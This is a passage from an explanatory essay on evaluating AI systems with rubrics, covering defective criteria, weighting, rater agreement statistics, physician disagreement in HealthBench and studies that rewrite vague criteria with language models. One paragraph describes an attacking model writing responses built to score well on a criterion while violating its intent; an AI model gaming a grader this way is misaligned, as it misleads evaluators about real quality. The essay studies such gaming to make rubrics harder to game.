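This comparison favours the classifier, so the 18-point gap doesn't show that measurement beats careful reading. The classifier learned from labelled examples, knew how each damaged rubric differed from its clean original, and never had to recognise a clean rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 saw each rubric by itself, without training examples, and 60 of the 540 were clean. Someone validating a published score usually has no clean original either, and Aich and colleagues say that diagnosis would then require norms from a larger population of rubrics.

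Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a clean rubric only 18% of the time, and two-thirds of the rubrics it called misaligned had some other defect or none. It identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification. Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric will therefore nearly always produce a complaint, but may still miss a criterion with no standard of evidence.

The measurements also work worst on the two defects that make criteria ill-defined, subjective language and ungrounded verification. These defects barely changed the measurements, whereas average CVR fell by 2.83 standard deviations when the planted criteria were hackable, 2.04 when they were rigid and 1.85 when they were misaligned. The classifier often confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, and it also confused misaligned with rigid criteria. Treating each pair as one defect raised its accuracy to 89.4%.

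Subjective language and ungrounded verification need different fixes. Subjective language needs a threshold, while ungrounded verification needs a standard of evidence, because even a precise threshold for "robust testing" doesn't settle whether raters should accept a company's own account of its testing. To tell the two problems apart, a reviewer can ask whether raters would still disagree if they knew all the facts. If they would, the problem is the wording; otherwise, it is the missing standard of evidence.

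Merging criteria made the rubric worse but raised its average relevance by 1.50 standard deviations, and merging more of them raised it further. Suppose a rubric has two equally important objectives, correct advice and honesty about uncertainty, and one criterion for each. Each criterion is fully relevant to one objective and irrelevant to the other, so each has an average relevance of 0.5. Merging them into "the advice is correct and honest about uncertainty" leaves a single criterion with a relevance of 1. The rubric's average has doubled, but raters can no longer give credit for one objective without the other. Anyone who picks or trains a rubric-writing model by average relevance will therefore reward merging criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside average relevance.

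These experiments have two other important limits. Each damaged rubric had only one kind of defect, whereas "responsible manner" has several. The expert panel was also simulated, and because one model played all five experts, they can share the same errors. Aich and colleagues repeated part of the work with three models from other companies and again found large falls in CVR for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria. The falls are therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that human experts would vote the same way.

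### Weights that contradict the panel

A rubric of sound criteria can still mislead if most of the weight is on the less important ones. To check for this, Aich and colleagues ranked the criteria in each of the 60 original rubrics by weight and by CVR, then compared the two rankings. In 12 rubrics, every criterion had the same CVR, so CVR could not rank them. In the other 48, the two rankings agreed weakly on average, with a mean rank correlation of 0.195, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, so the human experts had tended to put more weight on criteria that the panel thought less essential.

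The weights in those ten rubrics aren't necessarily wrong, since human experts and GPT-5.5 disagree and either could be right. Chance may also explain much of the disagreement. Copying half of a rubric's criteria added 7.3 on average, which suggests that the rubrics had roughly 14 criteria each. With so few criteria, a rank correlation varies by about 0.28 through chance alone. If every rubric had the same underlying correlation of 0.195, about 12 of the 48 would still come out negative. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to ask the rubric's writers to explain their weights.

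Failure score retention is easier to interpret. It is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and satisfying everything else. A core criterion is one that more than half of the panel calls essential. When all weights are positive and sum to 1,

failure score retention = 1 − the smallest weight on any core criterion

In the invented score, every criterion has a weight of 0.25, so failure score retention is 0.75. A system that got zero for refusing harmful requests and 100 for everything else would score 75, the same as A.

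Aich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a memo that must recommend whether to keep a project frozen. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the correct filename, an error statistic and clear headings, but only 1 point for the correct recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 of 16 points (94%). A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the statistic and 1 for the filename, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can score at most 4 of 9 points (44%).

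Across the 60 original rubrics, failure score retention averaged 0.950, but much of this is due to rubric length. A rubric with 14 equally weighted core criteria has a value of 0.93, and one with 37 has 0.97, however sensible the criteria are. The statistic is therefore useful for comparing rubrics of similar length, or two sets of weights for the same rubric. When a score averages many criteria, failing any one of them lowers it only slightly unless that criterion has a very large weight. If one failure should rule a system out, the rubric needs a separate rule for it. Aich and colleagues did not study such rules.

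Reading the criteria won't reveal bad weights. Across 105 versions of rubrics for 35 tasks, moving weight from core criteria to others raised failure score retention from 0.956 to as much as 0.996, but 16 of the 17 measurements used for the other defects did not respond.

### Rewriting a criterion from a safety rubric

The problems are easy to see in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). These frameworks are policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems acceptably low. The paper proposes seven criteria (credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny), broken down into 21 indicators. Graders grade each criterion from A to F.

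The rubric's makers acknowledge that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and may lead to inconsistent grades, and that the six grades may be hard to tell apart, especially in the middle. The grade definitions add to the difficulty because they combine how fully a framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A small company might work very hard on a framework that still has large gaps, and graders have no rule for turning this mix of effort and results into one letter.

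Several indicators have defects from the RIFT list. "Adequate safety margins" is subjective. Clarity combines four requirements, since the language must be understandable, precise, concise and consistent. The indicator on whether the company "allocates enough resources" needs a threshold, and also a standard of evidence because outsiders rarely see a safety team's budget. It overlaps with the empowerment indicator on whether staff have the resources they need.

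The makers advise against a single overall grade, partly because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria would not deserve praise. An equal-weight average that counts an A as 1 and an F as 0 would give it 5/7, or 71%. A footnote suggests multiplying the grades for three groups of criteria instead, each with its own weight. Multiplication does penalize a low grade, but the weights can't affect the ranking because they scale every framework's score by the same amount.

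External scrutiny is one of the easier criteria to repair. The original definition concerns "explicit commitments to be periodically scrutinized by third parties", but its two indicators are whether independent experts review the framework and whether third parties audit its implementation. Raters could reasonably disagree about how to score a company that has promised an audit but not yet had one, or that has had one without promising it, and about who counts as independent. The version below separates promises from actions and specifies the evidence for each.

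| Item | Pass if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review promised | The framework commits the company to an outside expert review before each new version takes effect | The sentence in the framework, which the rater copies out |
| Review done | Outside experts have reviewed the current version | A document by the reviewers that names the version |
| Audit promised | The framework commits the company to an outside audit of its implementation at least every 12 months | The sentence in the framework, which the rater copies out |
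| Audit done | Outside auditors completed one in the 12 months before the cut-off date and either interviewed staff or saw internal records | A document by the auditors that gives the date and describes their access |

Each item is worth one point. "Outside" means the reviewers neither work for the company nor own shares in it, although the company may pay their fee. Raters use only documents that were public on the cut-off date. A promise to act "where appropriate" doesn't count as a commitment. Raters also don't accept a company's own statement as evidence that a review or audit took place.

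Suppose a company says in its framework that it will "seek external input where appropriate", and says on its website that an unnamed firm audited it in March. Under the original wording, one rater might give it a B because an audit apparently took place, and another might give it a D because the company promises so little in the framework. Under the new wording, both raters would fail it on all four items and could point to the reason.

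The same checklist helps to find drawbacks in the new version. The 12-month limit is somewhat rigid, since the original offers annual audits only as an example, and a thorough audit every 18 months could be better than a quick one every year. The last item can also be partly gamed, because a friendly auditor could interview one employee and pass the company. No item covers the quality of the reviewers. The makers of the original call the difficulty of measurement "partly a feature rather than a bug", since it may be hard to specify precisely what a good framework contains. The rewritten criterion measures less than external scrutiny, so it should have a narrower name, such as "documented outside review and audit". Real raters should also try it, since they may find ambiguities that its writer missed.

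## Measuring how differently raters read the same criterion

Only a trial with several raters can show whether people apply the rewritten criterion for outside review and audit in the same way, however precise it looks. In a useful trial, the raters work alone from the same file of evidence. Each rates every system on every criterion and writes a short reason for each rating. The organisers keep every rating and reason, because a rater's total doesn't show which criterion caused a disagreement.

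If raters talk before they rate, they may all adopt the most confident person's reading, and the trial can no longer detect the others. If raters collect their own evidence, their ratings may differ only because their evidence does. If one rater scores system A and another scores system B, a strict rater can lower one system's score by several points, and nobody could tell that apart from a real difference between the systems.

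The written reason should state what evidence the rater relied on and how they interpreted the criterion. A trial should have at least three raters, because if there are only two and they disagree, you can't tell which one is unusual. Some weeks later, the raters should rate a sample of the same answers again without seeing their earlier ratings. This is the only direct way to find out how often raters disagree with themselves.

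### Raw agreement, Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α

Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 answers on "responsible manner".

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| First rater fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 10 = 70 answers, so their raw agreement is 70%. But both raters pass most answers, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. The first passes 80% and the second 70%, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which makes 62%. Cohen's κ measures how far they got beyond this:

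κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.21 is poor. A difference in strictness alone can't explain the disagreement. A stricter second rater could account for the 20 answers that only the first rater passed, but not for the 10 that only the second passed.

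Raw agreement is especially misleading when nearly everything passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated essay scoring, analysed human ratings of 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects. One criterion was whether the student had made a serious attempt. On one economics task, the raters agreed unanimously on this criterion for 93% of the answers, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.15 because they disagreed about the few answers that might have failed. With so few possible failures, 0.15 isn't strong evidence that the criterion was badly worded either, so it's best to publish both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

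κ compares two raters. Krippendorff's α, the statistic that Baumartz and colleagues used, also works with larger panels, missing ratings and numerical scales. For numerical ratings,

α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

where D_observed is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same system, and D_chance is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set.

In the invented example, suppose Mia gave the original ratings for responsible manner, and Noah and Priya then rated the same answers on that criterion. The ratings on the other three criteria stay the same.

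| Rater | A | B | C | Composite lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 90 | 65 | 70 | A by 2.5 |
| Noah | 80 | 55 | 60 | A by 2.5 |
| Priya | 80 | 75 | 70 | B by 2.5 |

For Mia and Noah, D_observed is 100 and D_chance is 340, so α is 0.71. For Mia and Priya, D_observed is 66.7 and D_chance is 160, so α is 0.58. Three systems are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows that α doesn't measure whether a disagreement changes the ranking. Noah's disagreement with Mia has no effect on the ranking and Priya's reverses it, yet the two α values aren't far apart.

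Researchers often treat an α above 0.8 as good and one of about 0.67 as tentatively acceptable. These thresholds help identify criteria that need attention, but they don't show whether a ranking of the systems can be trusted. That depends on how far apart the systems' scores are and whether raters disagree about the gaps between them.

### Slips, harsh raters and different readings

Raters can disagree because someone made a slip, because one of them is harsher than the others about everything, or because they read the criterion in different admissible ways. More careful raters would make fewer slips, and an analyst can correct for harshness by comparing each rating with that rater's own average. Neither remedy helps with different readings, which come from the criterion itself.

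Written reasons and a second round of ratings help tell these apart. Here are two rounds of ratings for "responsible manner", with a fourth rater, Tom, added.

| Rater | A, first round | A, second round | B, first round | B, second round | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 90 | 88 | 65 | 67 | A warns users more often |
| Noah | 80 | 82 | 55 | 54 | A warns users more often |
| Priya | 80 | 79 | 75 | 76 | Both explain what to do next |
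| Tom | 60 | 89 | 66 | 64 | First round: "A gives no warnings" |

Tom's rating of A rose by 29 points and his first reason was false, so he made a mistake. Noah is consistent and gives the same reason as Mia, but rates both systems about 10 points lower than she does. If he is also about 10 points lower on the other three criteria, he is simply harsh. Priya is as consistent as Noah, but she looks for something else, and the gap between A and B in her ratings is 5 points instead of 25. Noah and Priya both gave A an 80 in the first round, so an agreement statistic would show perfect agreement about A even though their reasons differed.

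Harshness is hard to distinguish from a different reading of the criterion. If Noah were strict only about responsible manner, he might have a higher cut-off for "responsible" than Mia, which a vague criterion permits. It seems best to count strictness as a trait of the rater only when it appears across most criteria. Both tests also have weaknesses. Raters may remember their earlier ratings, which makes them look more consistent than they are, and they may invent reasons for ratings they gave on instinct.

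LLM judges also need a second round of rating, because they can rate the same text differently on different runs (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025, *Rating Roulette*). Turning off the randomness in a judge's output would hide this inconsistency without showing that the rating is sound, so it's also worth rewording the instructions slightly and checking whether the rating changes. An LLM judge's explanations deserve even more suspicion than a person's because, as *Autorubric* warns, a model may write them to justify a verdict it reached in some other way.

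Raters can still disagree substantially after training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two education experts rated how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects in group conversations. After several rounds of calibration to align their standards, κ was still between 0.45 and 0.64. The raters in the German study also had training, a trial run and a discussion of their disagreements. Yet α was 0.04 for whether answers to one task reached a clear conclusion, a seemingly simple criterion. Baumartz and colleagues trace this mainly to one rater, whose ratings differed systematically from the others'. That rater seems more likely to have read the criterion differently than to have been careless, but it's hard to be sure without written reasons for the ratings.

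### What separates physicians who disagree

HealthBench, a dataset for testing models' answers to health questions, shows what an analyst can measure without a second round. In its validation data, 186 physicians judged whether answers met any of 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 combinations of question, answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Overall, 77% of the judgments were passes, so two picked at random would differ about 35% of the time. Comparing the two disagreement rates implies a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.36.

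The HealthBench paper listed many possible causes of disagreement between physicians, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and different attitudes to risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure some of them with a model that splits the variation in the pass-or-fail judgments into parts. Differences in harshness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, and ignoring the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

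Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation, mostly because some criteria are easier to meet than others, rather than because physicians disagreed. The paper's limitations section describes a further analysis that allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. These individual patterns accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to criteria. So perhaps 8% of the total variation comes from physicians applying particular criteria in their own consistent way, about three times as much as comes from general harshness. Physicians could produce this pattern by reading the criteria in different admissible ways, or by reading them the same way but using different personal cut-offs.

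The remaining 81.8% is an upper limit on the combined variation from how physicians respond to particular cases and from inconsistency within each physician. The true figure is probably much lower. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to these two sources, but their model has no term for the answer being judged, so the figure also includes differences between good and bad answers that every physician recognised.

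No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. The share could be large. In a study the paper cites, pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had previously classed as borderline and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

In the study, physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria that call for a value judgment, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in whether they disagreed. This doesn't show that wording is unimportant, because there were only 34 criteria to compare, most of them called for value judgments, and agreement among the three models that sorted them was only moderate (κ of about 0.43). A much better test would be to rewrite a criterion and have the physicians rate again, which nobody did.

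Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the questions by whether they involved uncertainty and where it came from. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of judgments where a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself didn't noticeably increase disagreement, which was 13.4% for those questions. This makes sense because two doctors who don't know the right treatment can still agree that an answer should say so. The labels explain only about 3% of the disagreement, but the effect of missing information is a good reason to check the file of evidence for gaps before blaming the criterion.

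### When more than one rating is correct

A careful rater may think that a vague criterion permits both "pass" and "fail" for the same answer, but most rating forms make the rater pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because it can exist within one person, so a panel can be unanimous even when every member thinks the other rating was also permitted.

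Suppose ten people rate whether a response is "harmful", and all of them consider yes and no equally defensible. People may be reluctant to call a response harmful, so all ten choose no. An LLM judge also rates yes and no as equally defensible, but it tends towards caution and chooses yes. The ratings show perfect agreement among the people and complete disagreement with the judge, although all eleven assessed the response the same way.

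Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a "response set", meaning every rating the rater considers reasonable. They prove that single choices can't in general reveal these sets, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding the option "either is reasonable".

The difference can change which LLM judge an evaluator picks. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* found that the usual method, which compares single choices, sometimes selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The average loss may be much smaller.

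An early version of the work used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, in data that merged "not toxic" with "hard to say". If none of the people in that merged group would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decisions about which comments to remove 61% of the time, and Mistral Small matched them 6% of the time. If 40% of the group would have accepted it, Claude matched them 42% of the time and Mistral 100%. The researchers had to assume these percentages because the original form lacked the one extra question that would have settled which model was the better judge.

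Response sets let a lazy rater tick every rating. Written reasons limit this if raters have to name the reading behind each rating they select. The names also matter for the composite score. Suppose a single rater accepts both Mia's reading and Priya's. Systems A and B then each score either 75 or 72.5, which looks like a tie. But when the rater uses the same reading for both systems, A leads under Mia's and B under Priya's.

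### How much of the disagreement reaches the total

Averaging reduces slips. Suppose each rating in the invented example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each criterion has a weight of 0.25, so it contributes an error of 2.5 points to the composite score. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the composite score is

√(4 × 2.5²) = 5

Comparing two systems brings in both systems' errors, so the standard deviation of the difference is

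√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

A leads by 2.5 points. Even if that lead is real, a new set of ratings would put B ahead about 36% of the time. Averaging over more raters divides the standard error by the square root of their number, so it would take 32 raters to make a 2.5-point lead twice its standard error.

This calculation is optimistic in one respect, because errors on different criteria often aren't independent. A rater who likes a system may mark it up on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. If errors on any two criteria correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of an equally weighted average of k criteria is

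10 × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If scores on each criterion have a standard deviation of 10 across raters, the average of four criteria has a standard deviation of 5 when raters' deviations on different criteria are uncorrelated, and 7.9 when they have a correlation of 0.5. With 37 criteria, the figures are 1.6 and 7.2. A long rubric therefore makes a score much more precise only if raters judge its criteria separately.

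Harshness has the opposite pattern. Noah marks everything 10 points low, which lowers every system's total by the full 10 points because all the criteria shift in the same direction. But this doesn't change the difference between A and B, as long as he rates both.

Adding raters makes the result look more certain, but it doesn't average out a reading they all share or make that reading a better choice. If every rater treats warnings as the sign of responsibility, a thousand raters will give a very precise estimate of how much each system warns. A leads by 2.5 points if they all share Mia's reading, and B does if they all share Priya's.

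When a panel is divided, who sits on it can decide the winner. Mia's reading of "responsible manner" puts A 25 points ahead of B, and Priya's puts it 5 points ahead. A needs an average gap of more than 15 points to make up for its lower ratings on other criteria, so it wins only if more than half of the panel reads the criterion as Mia does. If three of five raters do, A leads by 0.5. If one of those three is replaced by someone who agrees with Priya, B leads by 0.5. Outsiders can check for this only if the organisers publish each rater's ratings. The AI Safety Index keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check its results this way.

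LLM judges can also differ in ways that affect some systems more than others. *Autorubric* had two models judge three AI research assistants that search the literature and write reports, using 65 questions with 931 criteria in total. As mentioned earlier, the judges disagreed on 21.5% of individual judgments (κ = 0.53). The next table gives the average weighted share of criteria that each system met. The last column gives the benchmark makers' own results, obtained with an older judge.

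| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by different amounts for different models. It scored OpenAI 0.151 higher and Grok only 0.039 higher, so subtracting a constant from its scores wouldn't make the two judges agree. Both ranked Gemini first, but its lead over OpenAI was statistically significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (p = 0.003, compared with 0.219 for Gemini 3 Flash). The older judge ranked OpenAI narrowly first. All three judges ranked Grok last, which seems much safer to report than the order of the top two.

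### Why totals can agree when criteria don't

In the German study, raters often agreed more about a student's total than about the individual criteria. The total was the average of all the criteria except the check for a serious attempt. In the four economics tasks, α for the total was between 0.58 and 0.71, at least as high as for any criterion included in it. On the task where α was 0.04 for reaching a clear conclusion, it was 0.65 for the total.

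The pattern was weaker in medicine. Totals there had an α between 0.57 and 0.75, but many single criteria had a higher α, especially simple checks of whether a student had mentioned a particular symptom or treatment. So a total isn't always more reliable than a single clear criterion. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that raters can produce reliable overall ratings, which seems generous, since no total reached 0.8, their threshold for good agreement. Some of the agreement was also easy to achieve. When a rater decided that a student hadn't made a serious attempt, every other criterion automatically got the lowest rating, so raters who agreed that a blank answer wasn't a serious attempt also agreed on its total.

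Globerson and colleagues report an apparently larger improvement from single items to totals. They compared an LLM judge with human experts on students' creative work, and found a κ of 0.66 for single items and a correlation of 0.88 for totals. The judge and experts may well agree better on totals, but the gap between 0.66 and 0.88 doesn't measure by how much, because κ and correlation are different statistics. Uniform harshness doesn't affect a correlation, so a judge that marked every student 10 points too low could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

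Agreement on totals suggests that a different panel would have produced a similar ranking, but it doesn't show that the raters were measuring the same thing. Suppose one rater gives A 60 for honesty about uncertainty and 90 for responsible manner, and another gives it 90 and 60. They give the same ratings for accuracy and refusal, and both totals come to 75. A health service that cares most about honesty still doesn't know whether A is honest.

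Agreement also doesn't show that a rating is right. The German data had no agreed correct ratings, and Baumartz and colleagues point out that if an LLM rated more accurately than the human raters, adding it to the panel would lower the agreement. A validator who picks raters or judges only for their agreement with an existing panel could therefore reject the best one.

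## Rewriting, splitting or dropping a vague criterion

A trial can show that raters read a criterion differently, but not whose reading to follow. The makers of the score then have four options.

| Option | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the criterion | The makers know which reading they meant | The score ignores the other readings |
| Split it into narrower criteria | One word covers several qualities, and all of them matter | Someone has to choose a weight for each part |
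| Drop it | It's inessential, duplicates another criterion, or has no clear cases | The score covers less |
| Keep it and score it under each admissible reading | Several readings are defensible, and choosing one is a value judgment | The result may be a partial ranking |

Rewriting is easiest when a criterion's wording confuses raters but nobody disputes its intention. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave LLM judges an answer made up entirely of requests for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer should fail, then recorded a pass. Plainer wording might well fix this without requiring anyone to change their view of what a good answer is.

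"Responsible manner" is harder to rewrite. The makers could replace it with "names the main risk and one step that reduces it", but that would favour practical advice over caution, and some raters had good reason to look for caution.

A rewritten criterion can sound precise and still divide raters, so the score's makers should test it on concrete cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by asking raters whether the rule permits each of a set of cases. If a share p of them say yes, the disagreement on that case is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when four out of five do, and 0.96 when five raters split three to two. The rule's ambiguity is the average over all the cases. Dong and colleagues tested the measure on rules they had written so that tone was a poor guide to how much disagreement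 each rule caused. It distinguished the clear rules from the ambiguous ones even with simulated raters, while language models that rated the text's ambiguity directly could not.

### A test of rewriting without human labels

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether a language model could repair vague criteria without new human ratings. They used five LLM judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and sent them 129,770 requests. The data came from three datasets that already had human ratings, namely SummEval, HealthBench and USR Topical-Chat (a set of chatbot replies). Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began, but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than an external registry.

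An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the rubrics into smaller clauses, except for HealthBench's 34 criteria, which it left unchanged. It never had access to human ratings. The judges then rated a fifth of the material on every clause to show where they disagreed most. The editor rewrote the 23 most contested of the 75 clauses once each, after reading the answers that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples of answers that all five judges had passed or failed.

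The table gives the changes on the remaining material, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Agreement between judges (α) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | -0.007 (-0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | -0.012 (-0.031 to 0.007) | -0.023 (-0.043 to -0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (-0.011 to 0.023) |

The measure of agreement with humans differs between datasets, and for SummEval it is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and runs from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with the human experts.

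Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in α only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The changes on HealthBench and USR did not qualify. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench is not significant after correcting for nine tests (p = 0.155), although it looks significant in the table.

The gain in α on SummEval could have come from editing in general, since examples and extra context may help judges agree whichever clauses they accompany. As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite 23 randomly chosen clauses that the disagreement ranking had not selected, with the same instructions and the same rule for adding examples. This left α almost unchanged (0.572, compared with 0.577 for the original rubric), while rewriting the contested clauses raised it to 0.646, even though fewer of them received examples (12, compared with 16 of the 23 control clauses).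 This is good evidence that disagreement between judges shows where a rubric needs work.

On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with humans after the contested clauses were fixed than after random ones were fixed in the control, which makes the result for human agreement more worrying. On SummEval the difference was -0.022, with an interval from -0.043 to almost zero. All three intervals included zero, so the differences could be due to chance, but there's no sign that resolving the disputes brought the judges closer to people.

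This is probably because the editor could not tell which reading the human raters had used. If it rewrote "responsible manner" as "warns the user of risks", the judges would agree more with each other but no more with raters who had looked for practical advice. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement to find the vague clauses, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

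On HealthBench the editor changed only five criteria, which covered 15% of the judgments, so even a large effect on those criteria would have been hard to detect. The editor and three of the judges are Claude models, which may interpret the new wording the same way. Han and Kim also didn't test whether the two versions were equivalent, and the interval for SummEval doesn't rule out a small gain of 0.021 in human agreement.

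Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The SummEval experts rated under the original wording, and their average may mix several readings of it, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls rating indeterminacy. A judge that consistently applied one sensible reading might then agree with that average no better than a judge given the original wording. This is a reason to collect human ratings under the new wording before concluding that a rewrite failed.

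### Why other studies report gains

Three other studies report that changing a rubric made judges agree more with people. They differ from Han and Kim's study in whether they used human data and whether they deleted or rewrote criteria.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, delete criteria and use no human data to choose them. They estimate how measurable each criterion is from how often all the judges agree on it:

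measurability = (1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of answers)

The strictest version of the filter keeps a criterion only if the judges' agreement score on it is at least 0.80. With ten answers, the judges must agree on at least nine. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human ratings, this filter raised κ between the judges' majority verdicts and the human ratings from 0.604 to 0.743.

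This result isn't comparable with Han and Kim's, although it looks better. CalibratedRubric reuses the judges' existing verdicts, so the whole gain comes from leaving criteria out, and no judge moved closer to a human on any criterion. On two sets of finance tasks, the same setting kept only 286 of 624 criteria and 81 of 195. Measurability also had only a weak correlation with human agreement on JudgmentBench (r = 0.127). The correlation was much stronger on the finance tasks (r = 0.589 and 0.558), but there agreement was measured against another language model.

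In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses in which people had marked the one they preferred, and kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. Judges using the resulting rubric picked the preferred response in 68.6% of new pairs, up from 65.0%, but agreement between judges (α) fell from 0.531 to 0.499.

Roy and colleagues also tried rewriting, this time to stop bad responses from getting high scores. An attacking model wrote responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and the editor added clauses such as score caps. The attacks' success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at about 65%, and α fell slightly. Rewriting can therefore make a rubric harder to game without changing either kind of agreement much.

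Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, kept the criteria but changed how they presented them to two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They added context and three example essays with high, medium and low human scores, and asked about each criterion in a separate request. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters (τ) rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Llama 3.1 gained mainly from the separate requests, which raised its τ for word choice from 0.527 to 0.547. Adding the examples and context then lowered it to 0.507.

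Deletion and human data seem to explain different parts of these gains. Deleting criteria can raise agreement without human data, but the higher figure then applies to a smaller rubric. When the criteria stay the same, human data seems to matter more. Huynh and colleagues' examples showed the judges how people had scored real essays, while Han and Kim's showed only what the judges already agreed on. Separate requests helped without human data, but they change how a judge works through the rubric without requiring anyone to decide what a vague word means.

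None of these studies isolates the cause. PReMISE's more accurate rubric came from both deleting criteria and using human data. Its rewriting also drew on human preferences but had a different aim. A proper test would start with one set of contested criteria, rewrite or delete them with and without human ratings, and compare the four resulting versions on the same answers. It would also have to report how much of the original rubric each version still covers.

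### Splitting moves the dispute to the weights

Splitting suits a criterion whose wording covers several qualities that all belong in the score. In the invented score, "responsible manner" could become two criteria, "warns of risks" and "gives practical safety advice". Suppose A then gets 95 for warnings and 70 for advice, and B gets 55 and 80. Raters might agree on all four ratings, and readers would learn more about both systems than they could from a single rating.

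But the makers now have to decide how much each part counts. If the two parts split the old weight of 0.25 equally, A and B tie at 73.125. A leads if warnings get more of that weight, and B leads if advice does. The makers therefore face almost the same choice the raters faced when they had to decide what "responsible" means. If the makers avoid it by weighting all five criteria equally, A leads by 75 to 72, partly because "responsible manner" now makes up 40% of the score instead of 25%.

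Splitting doesn't reliably improve agreement either. When Huynh and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one overall rating of how well a response followed instructions, its τ with human raters was 0.536. Splitting the instructions into yes-or-no questions lowered τ to 0.464 with each question in a separate request, and to 0.167 with all of them in one request. They suggest this is partly because counting yes answers treats every question as equally important. Han and Kim found a smaller drop, with α falling from 0.577 to 0.556 when they presented the SummEval rubric as a list of clauses, before any rewriting.

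### What a score loses when a criterion goes

Dropping a criterion does little harm if the others measure the same quality. But the criteria in a safety score usually each cover a different part of safety, so dropping one changes what the score measures. In the invented example, dropping "responsible manner" also puts B ahead of A.

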